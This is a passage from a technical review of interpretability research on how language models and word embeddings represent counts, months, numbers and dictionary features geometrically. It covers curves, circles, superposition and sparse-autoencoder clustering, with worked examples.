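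The drawback is that some distant counts become more similar. On the two circles, counts 15 apart have a cosine similarity of −0.10, but counts 30 apart share a point on the faster circle and have a similarity of 0.65. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude, too, the similarity between two counts falls below zero as the counts get further apart and then rises again, a pattern they call ringing. They also showed that ringing appears whenever one finds the best approximation, in a few dimensions, of many vectors that resemble only their neighbors. Other researchers have derived similar ripples from word statistics.

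Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how well a line works for addition. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations and added along it, taking the number nearest to the result as the answer. The line fit with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be perfect), but for sums up to 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Neighboring numbers are so close together on a line that even a small error in position can give the wrong answer.

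### Rotating one curve against another

A curve also makes it easier to compare two counts. An attention head computes attention scores by taking inner products between a vector from the current token and vectors from earlier tokens. If counts were plain numbers on a line, the inner product of a count of 42 and a width of 50 would be 2,100, and it would keep growing with the count without any distinct change as the count approached 50.

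The inner product of two vectors of fixed length on a circle is largest when their angles match. Suppose each character is worth 2°, so a width of 50 is at 100°. If the head compared the count with the width directly, the inner product would peak at a count of 50, which is too late. If the head first turns the count forward by 16°, the peak comes at 42, eight characters before the limit. With a width of 80, the same turn puts the peak at 72.

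Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude that do this. At line breaks, the model represents the line width on a separate curve. The heads' weights twist one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A single head can't give the remaining space precisely. For example, one head's output was similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model therefore uses several heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a new curve for the remaining space.

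Late in the model, the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A single flat boundary can then separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to average activations and tested it on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it should not, the boundary ranked them correctly 91% of the time.

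All of this can also be described one dictionary entry at a time. The entry for counts of 35 to 50 and the entry for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters together activate an entry for being near the limit, and a table of weights between entries describes what each head does. Gurnee and colleagues consider the two descriptions equivalent, apart from what the dictionary fails to rebuild. They needed the entries to find the curves, since an earlier attempt without them had made little progress. But they call the long list of entries and weights a "complexity tax" on the explanation. The twist accounts for all the matches between counts and widths at once, whereas the table would list each match separately.

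The dictionary entries for character counts are also less arbitrary than those on an evenly filled circle, which landed in different places in each training run. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the counts into similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line of text gives the entries a fixed point from which to develop.

### The counting curve in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study with models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using text wrapped at 150 characters. Larger models were not always better at predicting line breaks. Pythia-410m predicted 64% of them, while the larger GPT-2 XL predicted 20%. Most of the models that did well had a smooth curve for the count, and three principal components captured nearly all of it. The layers where the curve was clearest came later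 than in Claude.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters. This is close to the test's line length of 150 characters, so the period may depend on the range of counts that T-Tech sampled. The periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number helix have no such obvious link to the range tested.

T-Tech did not test whether the models use the curve, but Todd and colleagues did for Llama. Removing the curve's three dimensions at layer 5 made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They also repeated their training experiment, this time rewarding the model for placing each count on an ideal helix. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 for ordinary training on line breaks. Rewarding evenly spaced points on a line reduced it to 8.4, so most of the gain did not require a helix as the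 target. This is only weak evidence that the bend is unimportant, however, because training on a line left the rest of the curve in place. As with the months, copying the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only slightly, to 12.9.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small model as it learns to break text into lines of a fixed width. The curve forms fairly suddenly, at the same time as the model's predictions become accurate. Removing the subspace for the count has no effect early in training, but has a growing effect as the curve forms.

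The geometry of Claude's line breaking also appears in other tasks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of a fixed length that end in a given word. They found that the model uses the same geometric pattern to compare its current position with the target length and estimate how much is left. It also uses this mechanism in ordinary text, including when it has to infer the target length from context.

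## How word statistics produce the circle of months

Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn one fixed vector for each word, called a word embedding, using only which words appear near each other. Their vectors for the months form a circle in calendar order, even though these programs don't add numbers or count characters, tasks for which a curve is useful. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive this circle from how often words occur together and argue that the circles in language models have the same origin.

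### A table of word pairs

Karkada and colleagues used 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 25,000 words. For every pair of words i and j, they counted how often the two appear within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. Dividing by the total gives Pᵢⱼ, the probability of the pair. If the two words were unrelated, this would equal PᵢPⱼ, the product of their separate probabilities. The table compares the two quantities:

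Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry is 0 for a pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts and 0.67 for a pair that does so twice as often. No entry can exceed 2.

Earlier work had shown that training word2vec comes close to finding the vectors whose inner products best match this table. In the simplest case the match is exact, so the table is the Gram matrix of the embeddings and determines their arrangement. Embeddings with fewer dimensions can keep only the table's strongest patterns. Each pattern is an eigenvector, a list with one number per word. Multiplying the list by the table scales every number by the same factor, the eigenvalue. A word's coordinate along a pattern is its number in the eigenvector, once the eigenvector is scaled to length 1, times the square root of the eigenvalue.

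### Four seasons on a circle

The derivation assumes that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, so January and February should be as closely associated as November and December. Each row of the months' table is then the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the table circulant. The patterns of a circulant table are sine and cosine waves, whatever numbers it contains.

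Four seasons are enough to see how this works. Suppose a season has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbors and 0.2 with the opposite season:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying this table by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), so that list is a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.8. There are four patterns in all:

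| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 |

The pattern with eigenvalue 2.2 gives every season the same coordinate, so principal component analysis removes it when it subtracts the average from the vectors. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8 are a cosine and a sine wave that complete one cycle per year. When each wave is scaled to length 1, its nonzero entries are ±0.71, and multiplying them by √0.8 gives ±0.63. Winter is therefore at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63), on a circle of radius 0.63. The figure is a circle and not an ellipse because the two eigenvalues are equal, which follows from the statistics having the same pattern for every season.

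The last pattern adds a third coordinate, which is 0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn. This bends the circle into a saddle shape. Twelve months have more waves than four seasons, with two cycles per year, three cycles and so on. If the association between months fades steadily as they get further apart, the slower waves have larger eigenvalues. A plot of the first two components then shows a circle, and the third component adds the rise and fall seen in three-dimensional plots of the months.

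### Sequences with two ends

Years do not wrap around, so their table is not circulant even if it depends only on the interval. Karkada and colleagues solved this case on the assumption that association fades exponentially, as exp(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the interval and σ sets how fast it fades. The coordinates are again waves, but they do not complete a whole number of cycles. The size of the nth wave is

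aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²))

where kₙ is its frequency. Faster waves are smaller, so the years lie on an open curve with progressively finer ripples. These waves also explain why a linear probe can read the year from the embedding. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each additional wave improves the approximation.

The embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves except for kinks around the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that the association between two years no longer depends only on the interval between them. The kinks are good evidence for the theory, because the geometry departs from the prediction where the theory's assumption fails.

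The assumption holds fairly well for months. Storan, Tolias and Miolane tested it on a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026). Replacing each pair's entry with the average for its interval preserved 87% of the variation in the table. The months' positions along the first four components matched the predicted ones with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the names.

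A second assumption, that the table has no negative eigenvalues, is false for Wikipedia, where about half are negative. Karkada and colleagues say this is why their theory usually gets the overall size of the figure wrong. The theory still gives the right frequencies and relative sizes of the waves.

### From word embeddings to language models

Karkada and colleagues then looked for the same shapes in Gemma 2 2B. They completed the sentence "The month of the year is" with each month and recorded the activation at the last token. They did the same with years and US states. The months formed a circle and the years a rippled curve. For the states, the strongest patterns varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts if neighboring states tend to occur together. The researchers had to leave out one pattern, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

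"May" is an exception that lies off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it also lies off the circle when the prompt is only that word, but in a sentence it moves towards its place on the circle over successive layers. The language model can use context to separate the two meanings, which share one vector in the word embeddings.

This comparison rests mainly on plots that look alike, and nobody retrained Gemma on altered text to see whether its circle would change. The derivation therefore explains the circle in word embeddings and makes a similar circle in language models unsurprising, but it does not prove that the two circles have the same cause.

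### The deletion experiment

Word embeddings can still arrange the months in a circle, in the right order, without data on how often months occur together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every entry between two months in the table of word statistics to 0, the value for unrelated words, and computing new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they edited the table, not the text. The inner products between the new month vectors came close to the deleted entries.

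The explanation is that many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Each word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the time of year, the association between any two seasonal words depends only on the interval between their peaks. The large table for all seasonal words is then circulant too, and the months are just twelve of its rows.

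An example with the four seasons shows why the deletion does so little. Suppose we add ten other words for each season, such as "ski" and "snow" for winter, give each the same entries as its season, and then set all entries between the names of the seasons to 0. In this table of 44 words, the three largest eigenvalues belong to the constant pattern and the two yearly waves. An embedding that keeps only these three still places the names of the seasons on a circle, with a radius of 0.58 instead of 0.63. With only one other word per season, the radius would be 0.42. The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the number of deleted entries stays the same.

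The circle returns because the embedding is too small to reproduce the edited table exactly. It keeps the patterns that many words share and drops exceptions such as the zeros. Vectors that reproduced the table exactly would also reproduce the zeros, and the names of the seasons would not form a circle.

Karkada and colleagues tested this explanation by computing embeddings from much smaller tables. After they deleted the entries between months, the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) sets out to explain why word analogies are similarly robust. The analogy from "king" to "queen" still works after all the word pairs that make it up are removed from the text.

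### When interference helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, by a team at Imperial College London, uses the 2022 toy model of superposition to study how correlations in text affect features in superposition. Word embeddings do not show this because they have no ReLU and no features to reconstruct. The team replaced the toy model's random inputs with real text. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia and has 10,000 entries, one for each of the most common words left after removing words like "the". Each feature is the presence of one word, so an entry is 1 if its word occurs in the passage and 0 if it does not. Researchers call such an input a bag of words because it does not record word order or repetition.

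In the original toy model, interference was an error that the ReLU had to remove. When features are correlated, it can be useful. Suppose two words always occur together and the network gives both the same vector, of length 0.71. When both are present, each reading is 0.5 from the word itself plus 0.5 from the other word, which adds up to the correct value of 1. If one occurred alone, both readings would be 0.5.

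The Imperial team found this effect for words connected with the Beatles. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly restored it. In 81% of the real passages that contain it, the other words brought its reading closer to 1. Similarly, "December" raises the reading for "Christmas". In a passage that mentions all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel out. The ReLU is still needed because a passage about related subjects may not contain the word itself. The learned constant for each word is negative, so weak evidence from the context alone gives a reading of zero, but the network also underestimates "Christmas" in passages where nothing else points to it.

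Weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favors this solution. In the example of two words on one line, the squared lengths add up to 1, whereas two separate vectors of length 1 would give 2. A network that uses the ReLU to remove interference generally needs a vector of length about 1 for each feature, so the sum is roughly the number of features. If a network instead projects the input onto its main correlated patterns, the sum equals the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 and 1,000. In the team's trained networks, words grouped by subject when there were 200 dimensions. The groups were weaker with 800 dimensions but, as expected, reappeared when the team added weight decay.

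The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. Principal component analysis of the raw inputs gave the same circle, because January appears in more passages with December and February than with August. A linear readout could recover the months with an R² of 0.98, so recovering them did not require the ReLU.

### The same twelve features with more room

The number of dimensions available can change this arrangement. The Imperial team trained networks with different numbers of dimensions on an artificial data set of twelve features in a cycle, in which neighbors were often active together. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed antipodal pairs. Six dimensions are just enough to give each of the six pairs its own line. With twelve, all the features were perpendicular, so their vectors showed no trace of the cycle.

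The features and their correlations were the same in every network, so the statistics of the data alone do not determine the arrangement. A feature in these networks remains the same feature when its neighbors change, as in the classifiers trained on uncorrelated inputs.

Extra dimensions remove the circle in the toy network because the network only has to restore its input, and perpendicular vectors do that perfectly. A word embedding has to make inner products match the table of associations, so related words must have similar vectors, and extra dimensions make the match more exact. A language model learns to predict words from their context, which is closer to the embedding task. This may be why circles of months survive in models with thousands of dimensions.

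Real text can also produce several arrangements in one network. As the Imperial team increased the number of dimensions in the bag-of-words network, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another while the Roman numerals were still arranged in order.

### Presence and value

Circles also appear when the data contain no correlations. In modular addition, every pair of numbers can occur equally often, but networks trained on it still place the numbers on circles. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* explains this by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something is present, such as the word "March", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature represents a number, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, and a linear readout can recover that number.

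Presence-coding features should form a shape only if they are correlated and the network has limited space for them, whereas value-coding features form one automatically. For example, if a network stores the cosine and sine of an angle along two directions, a plot along those directions will show a circle regardless of how much space the network has.

To test this, the Imperial team trained a small network to say in which of eight compass directions one US city lies from another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the network could not learn which cities tend to occur together. A linear readout fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The network was 98% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 93% when the team kept only the directions for the coordinates in its internal representations, and to 22% when the team removed only those directions.

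The distinction between presence coding and value coding affects the dispute over what "linear" means. With presence coding, a longer vector for "March" can stand for stronger evidence of March. With value coding, the feature may represent a cosine, and doubling it gives a different cosine or a number that is not a cosine. The team therefore suggests that value-coding features may be an exception to the rule that features scale, while the circle of months need not conflict with any version of the linear representation hypothesis. They leave open how to tell the two kinds apart in a large model. The weekday circle looks more like presence coding, since it has seven states and no good evidence of anything between them, while the number circles on which Llama's neurons add vectors look more like value coding.

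### Chords and stars

A symmetrical table can also produce shapes other than a circle. In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the derivation to other symmetries. A symmetry here is a set of moves that rearrange the words but leave the table of associations unchanged. For months, the moves are shifts around the calendar. For each kind of symmetry, the patterns that replace sine and cosine waves come from group theory.

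The example from music is the 24 major and minor chords. Transposition shifts every chord up by the same interval, and inversion exchanges major and minor chords. In 371 chorales by Bach, a table unchanged by both operations accounts for 82% of the variation in how often chords occur near each other. The theory predicts that the major chords and the minor chords each form a circle in the same plane, and the chord embeddings matched the predicted positions with an average cosine of 0.98. Around each circle, the chords follow the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to show which keys are closely related.

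For stars and constellations, the moves are rotations of the sky. Other researchers had found that language models arrange 188 of these objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues predicted further patterns, the spherical counterparts of the faster waves, and found them in the expected order in five of seven models. Predicting new patterns is a stronger result than explaining the sphere, which was already known.

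Their evidence that the sphere comes from text is weaker. A general Wikipedia sample showed no link between how close two objects are in the sky and how often their names appear together. The researchers searched 24 astronomy books for such a link and kept the four that had it. Embeddings from those four books form a rough sphere, with an average cosine of 0.55 to the true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled names. But they selected the books by how well the word associations fit a sphere, which favored this result. Storan and colleagues suggest that a large model has read far more stargazing text than four books. They also say that many families of words will have no such symmetry, and that their theorems apply to word embeddings, not directly to language models.

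### Inherited relations or a shared variable

One interpretation of these results is that a network learns relations from its training text, so January is near February in activation space because the two words often occur near each other. Another is that the text and the network both reflect the time of year, which affects how people use thousands of words.

The deletion experiment supports the shared-variable explanation, since the circle does not depend on the months occurring together. *Convergent Evolution* reports a similar experiment with numbers in real language models. The researchers trained transformers, the usual type of language model, on text in which no two numbers ever appeared in the same context, then tested how well a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding. The score fell from 85.4 to 45.0, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The words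 around each number were enough to produce part of the structure, but numbers appearing together supplied much of the rest. When the researchers replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the score fell to chance. The embeddings still had strong periodic components with periods of 2, 5 and 10, so such components alone do not show that a model has organized its numbers usefully.

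But the network has access to the time of year only through words. A hidden variable can explain the statistics of text even if the network represents nothing beyond those statistics. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell by decoding whether a network represents anything more. Linear probes on Llama-2-7B's activations predict the coordinates of places worldwide with an R² of about 0.9, which some researchers took as evidence of an internal map. Fixed vectors for the same places, learned from Wikipedia, reached 0.79, the same as the smaller language model Pythia-2.8B. Most of the language models' advantage over simple averages of word vectors came from placing items in the right country. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probes' training, they could not locate its places from any of the representations.

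Barenholtz concludes only that successful decoding is compatible with both explanations, not that language models lack a map. Telling the explanations apart requires cases in which the variable and the usual associations disagree. For months, these could be stories set in Australia, where December falls in summer. If a model's activations for December moved towards July in such stories, that would be evidence that the model tracks the season as well as the words that usually appear near "December".

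Some networks develop a global arrangement even when there is no hidden variable to recover. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which transformers memorized the links in an artificial network of points, one pair at a time. The vectors came to reflect how many steps apart any two points were, including points that had never appeared together, although a lookup table of links would have served the training task equally well. The arrangement appeared even when no limit on space forced the model to compress, so scarcity of dimensions cannot be the only cause of such geometry. In a simplified model, the researchers traced the arrangement to a tendency of training to favor broad patterns over fine ones, but they could not fully explain it in transformers.

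These cases have different implications for whether relations are more basic than features. If each month gets its position from its own ties to words such as "ski" and "beach", the order of the months follows from facts about each month separately, and "January" would sit near "February" even if no text mentioned both. In the memorized networks, a point has no properties except its links to other points, so its position can only come from those links. Months in real text seem closer to the first case, and numbers appear to get their positions in both ways.

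## Clusters and regions in sparse-autoencoder dictionaries

Each circle, helix or curve described so far represents the values of one concept. A sparse autoencoder for a large model can have millions of entries covering all kinds of subjects, and these entries also form geometric patterns. In the toy networks of 2022, features that occurred together became perpendicular when there were enough dimensions. In dictionaries for language models, entries with related meanings tend to point in similar directions.

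### Neighborhoods and splitting

In 2024, Anthropic trained dictionaries of about one million, four million and 34 million entries on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry in the largest is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The entries with the most similar vectors include those for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz. The vectors for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are less similar, and those for tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, are less similar still.

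The smallest dictionary has one entry for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Anthropic had already seen it in 2023 in a one-layer language model. A dictionary of 512 entries had one entry for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary characters. A dictionary of 4,096 entries had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes readable text. The split between letters and digits followed a real difference in the model's predictions, because the digit entry made further digits less likely than the letter entry did. This matches how the model divides text, since two digits in a row would usually form one token.

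Anthropic's explanation for the neighborhoods is that features with similar effects on the output need similar vectors. For example, any feature active on a full stop should make a capital letter more likely next, whatever the text is about. Features in the toy networks had no such reason to have similar vectors, because each had its own output. On this account, a small dictionary has one entry for a whole group of similar features, and a larger one has separate entries for them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* raises another possibility, that neighboring entries each cover part of one curved shape.

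### Entries that combine features

As dictionaries grow, they gain new features as well as splitting existing ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved entries between dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 small and measured how well the resulting dictionaries reconstructed activations. Adding entries unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information. Adding entries similar to existing ones tended to increase the error, because they duplicated information. Some of these similar entries resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they combine features.

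Their example uses objects that come in three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each color and each shape, can describe every object with two active entries. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one active entry per object, so the sparsity penalty favors the larger dictionary.

Combining features in this way also creates neighborhoods. Suppose the six vectors for colors and shapes are perpendicular. The entry for "blue square" then points halfway between blue and square, and its cosine with "blue circle" is 0.5. Each of the nine entries has a cosine of 0.5 with the four that share its color or shape, and 0 with the other four. The dictionary therefore has a neighborhood of blue things and a neighborhood of squares, although the six underlying features have no such groups.

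Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in real dictionaries by training a second autoencoder on the vectors of the first. It broke the entry for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The entries also depend on the random values from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B that differed only in these values, and just 30% of the entries were shared. Neighborhoods may be more stable. When Anthropic mapped its three one-layer dictionaries of different sizes together, entries for base64 from all three fell into the same cluster, as did entries for Arabic script. Confirming this across random seeds would be a reason to treat the region as a better unit of description than the entry.

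### Parallelograms

In the example with colors and shapes, the step from "blue circle" to "blue square" is the same as the step from "red circle" to "red square", so the four entries form a parallelogram. Li and colleagues searched Gemma-2-2b for such figures, which they call crystals. Four vectors a, b, c and d form a parallelogram if b − a ≈ d − c. If the differences share a direction but differ in length, the figure is a trapezoid. For Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern, the shared direction would represent the relation between a country and its capital.

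They calculated the differences between pairs of vectors and grouped similar ones with a standard clustering method, expecting each group to match a relation. They found mostly noise among the dictionary entries. They then tried the model's own early activations for pairs of words with known relations, but the shapes were still far from parallelograms. The differences varied most with word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words.

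Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions along which different relations are far apart compared with the spread within each relation. The groups became much tighter, and the figures became much closer to parallelograms and trapezoids.

This is evidence about activations, not about the dictionary, where the search had failed. The method also relies on the groupings it is supposed to find, because the researchers label each pair with its relation. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, it can separate even arbitrary groups if there are few enough pairs. A stronger test would use pairs that played no part in choosing the directions.

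### Entries that are active in the same text

The evidence for the larger groups is stronger. Li and colleagues asked whether entries that are active in the same text also have similar vectors. They used the dictionary of about 16,000 entries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and ran 50,000 documents through the model, divided into blocks of 256 tokens. They counted two entries as occurring together if both were active above a strength of 1 anywhere in the same block.

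They tried five ways of turning these counts into a similarity score. The one that matched the geometry best was the phi coefficient:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(a a′ b b′)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both entries are active, m₀₀ the number in which neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one is. The first entry is active in a blocks and inactive in a′, and b and b′ are the same counts for the second entry. Suppose there are 1,000 blocks and each entry is active in 100 of them. By chance, they would be expected to occur together in 10 blocks, which gives φ = 0. If they occur together in 50, φ is 0.44.

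Li and colleagues grouped the entries by these scores with spectral clustering and called the groups lobes, after the lobes of the brain. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split mainly into a group for short messages and dialogue and a group for scientific papers.

The lobes come only from the text in which entries are active. To compare them with the vectors, Li and colleagues grouped the entries again, this time by cosine similarity, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. Their measure was the adjusted mutual information:

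AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

I is the mutual information between the two groupings, the same quantity as in the separability index. E is the value of I expected by chance, and H is the average entropy of the two groupings, which I would equal if the groupings were identical. The result is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

They also trained a linear classifier on 80% of the entries to predict an entry's lobe from its vector. They tested it on the rest and averaged its accuracy over the lobes so that a large lobe could not dominate the score.

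The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the result with shuffled cosine-group labels, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above its result with random vectors. Pairs of entries with more similar vectors also had higher phi coefficients. The link was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12, which suggests that the network's own processing contributes to it.

### What the comparisons rule out

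The figures of 954 and 74 measure how unlikely the result is under chance, not how strong the link is. For example, if two methods each divide 16,000 entries into equal halves and agree on 65% of them, their adjusted mutual information is only 0.07. That is still about 1,000 standard deviations above the shuffled average, because shuffling so many labels almost always gives agreement very close to 50%.

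Both comparisons also test a weak hypothesis, that an entry's vector is unrelated to the text in which the entry is active. An entry usually becomes active when the activation lies far enough along a direction similar to its vector. If code and prose produce activations in different parts of the space, an entry whose vector points towards the code part will tend to be active on code, even if the vector is otherwise arbitrary. This is not guaranteed, because the encoder determines which entries are active. Bal points out that an entry can have the right vector and still almost never be active, because the encoder selects competing entries instead. But some link between angle and co-occurrence would be unsurprising in any working dictionary.

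A more demanding comparison would start with random vectors, train an encoder to use them, and count again which entries occur together. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of this kind on the same layer of the same model, though with about 74,000 entries. In one version, the vectors were fixed and equally likely to point in any direction. In another, the fixed vectors had the same covariance as the model's activations, so more of them pointed in directions where activations vary most. In a third, training could change the vectors, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting vector.

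| Dictionary vectors | Variation explained | Finding a concept with one entry | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Near random starting vectors | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed, all directions equally likely | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Fixed, covariance of activations | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Matching the covariance raised the variation explained from 0.43 to 0.57, although every vector was still random. The overall shape of a dictionary therefore helps it rebuild activations even when no vector has been chosen for its meaning. This kind of dictionary would be a better baseline for the lobes than vectors scattered evenly in all directions.

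The limit of 0.8 leaves room for clusters in the near-random version, so that version does not show that arrangement is unimportant. Entries with perpendicular starting vectors can all lean towards one shared direction until the cosine between any two of them is 0.36. Korznikov and colleagues scored the dictionaries' performance but did not measure whether their entries clustered.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

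Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. A separate language model then wrote a description of each dictionary entry and used it to predict where the entry would be active. In the larger models, these predictions were often about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones.

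Most entries in random networks responded to one token or a few, while entries in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a randomized one-layer model similarly produced many single-token entries, along with others that made little sense.

These experiments judged entries one at a time, so they do not show whether lobes would appear in a random network. Words such as "return" and "import" occur in the same documents regardless of the network. Training would be responsible for the match between geometry and co-occurrence if their vectors were unrelated in a network where even the word embeddings were random, but not if the vectors were still similar. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms. Correlations in text are one possible explanation,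 since they were enough to group words by subject in the toy network of *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*.

### Flat maps and the shape of the whole cloud

Li and colleagues drew the lobes with t-SNE, a method that places points on a flat map so that neighbors tend to stay together. The maps show distinct regions, but t-SNE can exaggerate gaps. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that data with almost no separation can produce exactly the same map as strongly clustered data, because adding the same number to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. Suppose there are two groups, and the squared distance is 1 between points in the same group and 4 between points in different groups. Adding 96 gives 97 and 100, so points in different groups are only 1.5% further apart than points in the same group, but the map still shows two clear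 clusters.

Dictionary entries are vulnerable to this because most pairs are nearly perpendicular, and so almost equally far apart. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are 1.41 apart, and two with a cosine of 0.1 are 1.34 apart. The objection does not affect the statistical tests, which used the original vectors, but it does make the maps poor evidence for sharp borders between lobes.

Li and colleagues measured how much the vectors in the whole dictionary vary along each principal component. These variances, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, fell approximately as a power of their rank. They would be roughly equal if the vectors were scattered equally in all directions. In layer 12 the exponent was −0.47, so the hundredth-largest variance was about a ninth of the largest. In layers 0 and 24 the exponents were −0.24 and −0.25, so it was about a third.

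The researchers suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer dimensions. The dictionary's training could also contribute. Anthropic found that a concept is more likely to have its own entry if it occurs often in the training text. Common subjects therefore get more entries, which widens the cloud in their directions. A dictionary trained on different text could have a different slope for the same network.

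Li and colleagues also report that clustering is strongest in the middle layers, but this result is hard to interpret. They measure clustering by how far the entropy of the cloud falls below that of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. More clustering should therefore give a higher value, but the values they report for the middle layers are lower.

### Groups without a matching geometry

Groups of entries that occur together do not always have similar vectors. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied two networks trained on gene activity in single cells. In one, Geneformer, the entries formed 141 groups across 18 layers, with themes such as cell division and immune signaling. These groups covered at least 96% of the entries in every layer. But maps of the vectors showed no visible structure, and pairs within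 a group barely differed in similarity from pairs in different groups (effect size 0.075).

Part of the contrast with Gemma may come from how co-occurrence was counted. Kendiukhov counted entries as occurring together only if they were active at the same position in the input. At a single position, two entries with similar vectors are largely redundant, and a limit of 32 active entries discourages using both. Within a block of 256 tokens, similar entries can be active at different positions and still count as occurring together. If so, whether entries that occur together have similar vectors depends partly on the length of input over which co-occurrence is counted.

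Other measures of similarity give different groups. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) describes each entry of a GPT-2 small dictionary by a network of the tokens that appear near its strong activations. The paper groups entries by these networks and finds families for punctuation, scripts and code templates that grouping by angle does not recover. The entries of a dictionary are therefore related in several ways, and its geometry captures only some of them.

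### From a region to a computation

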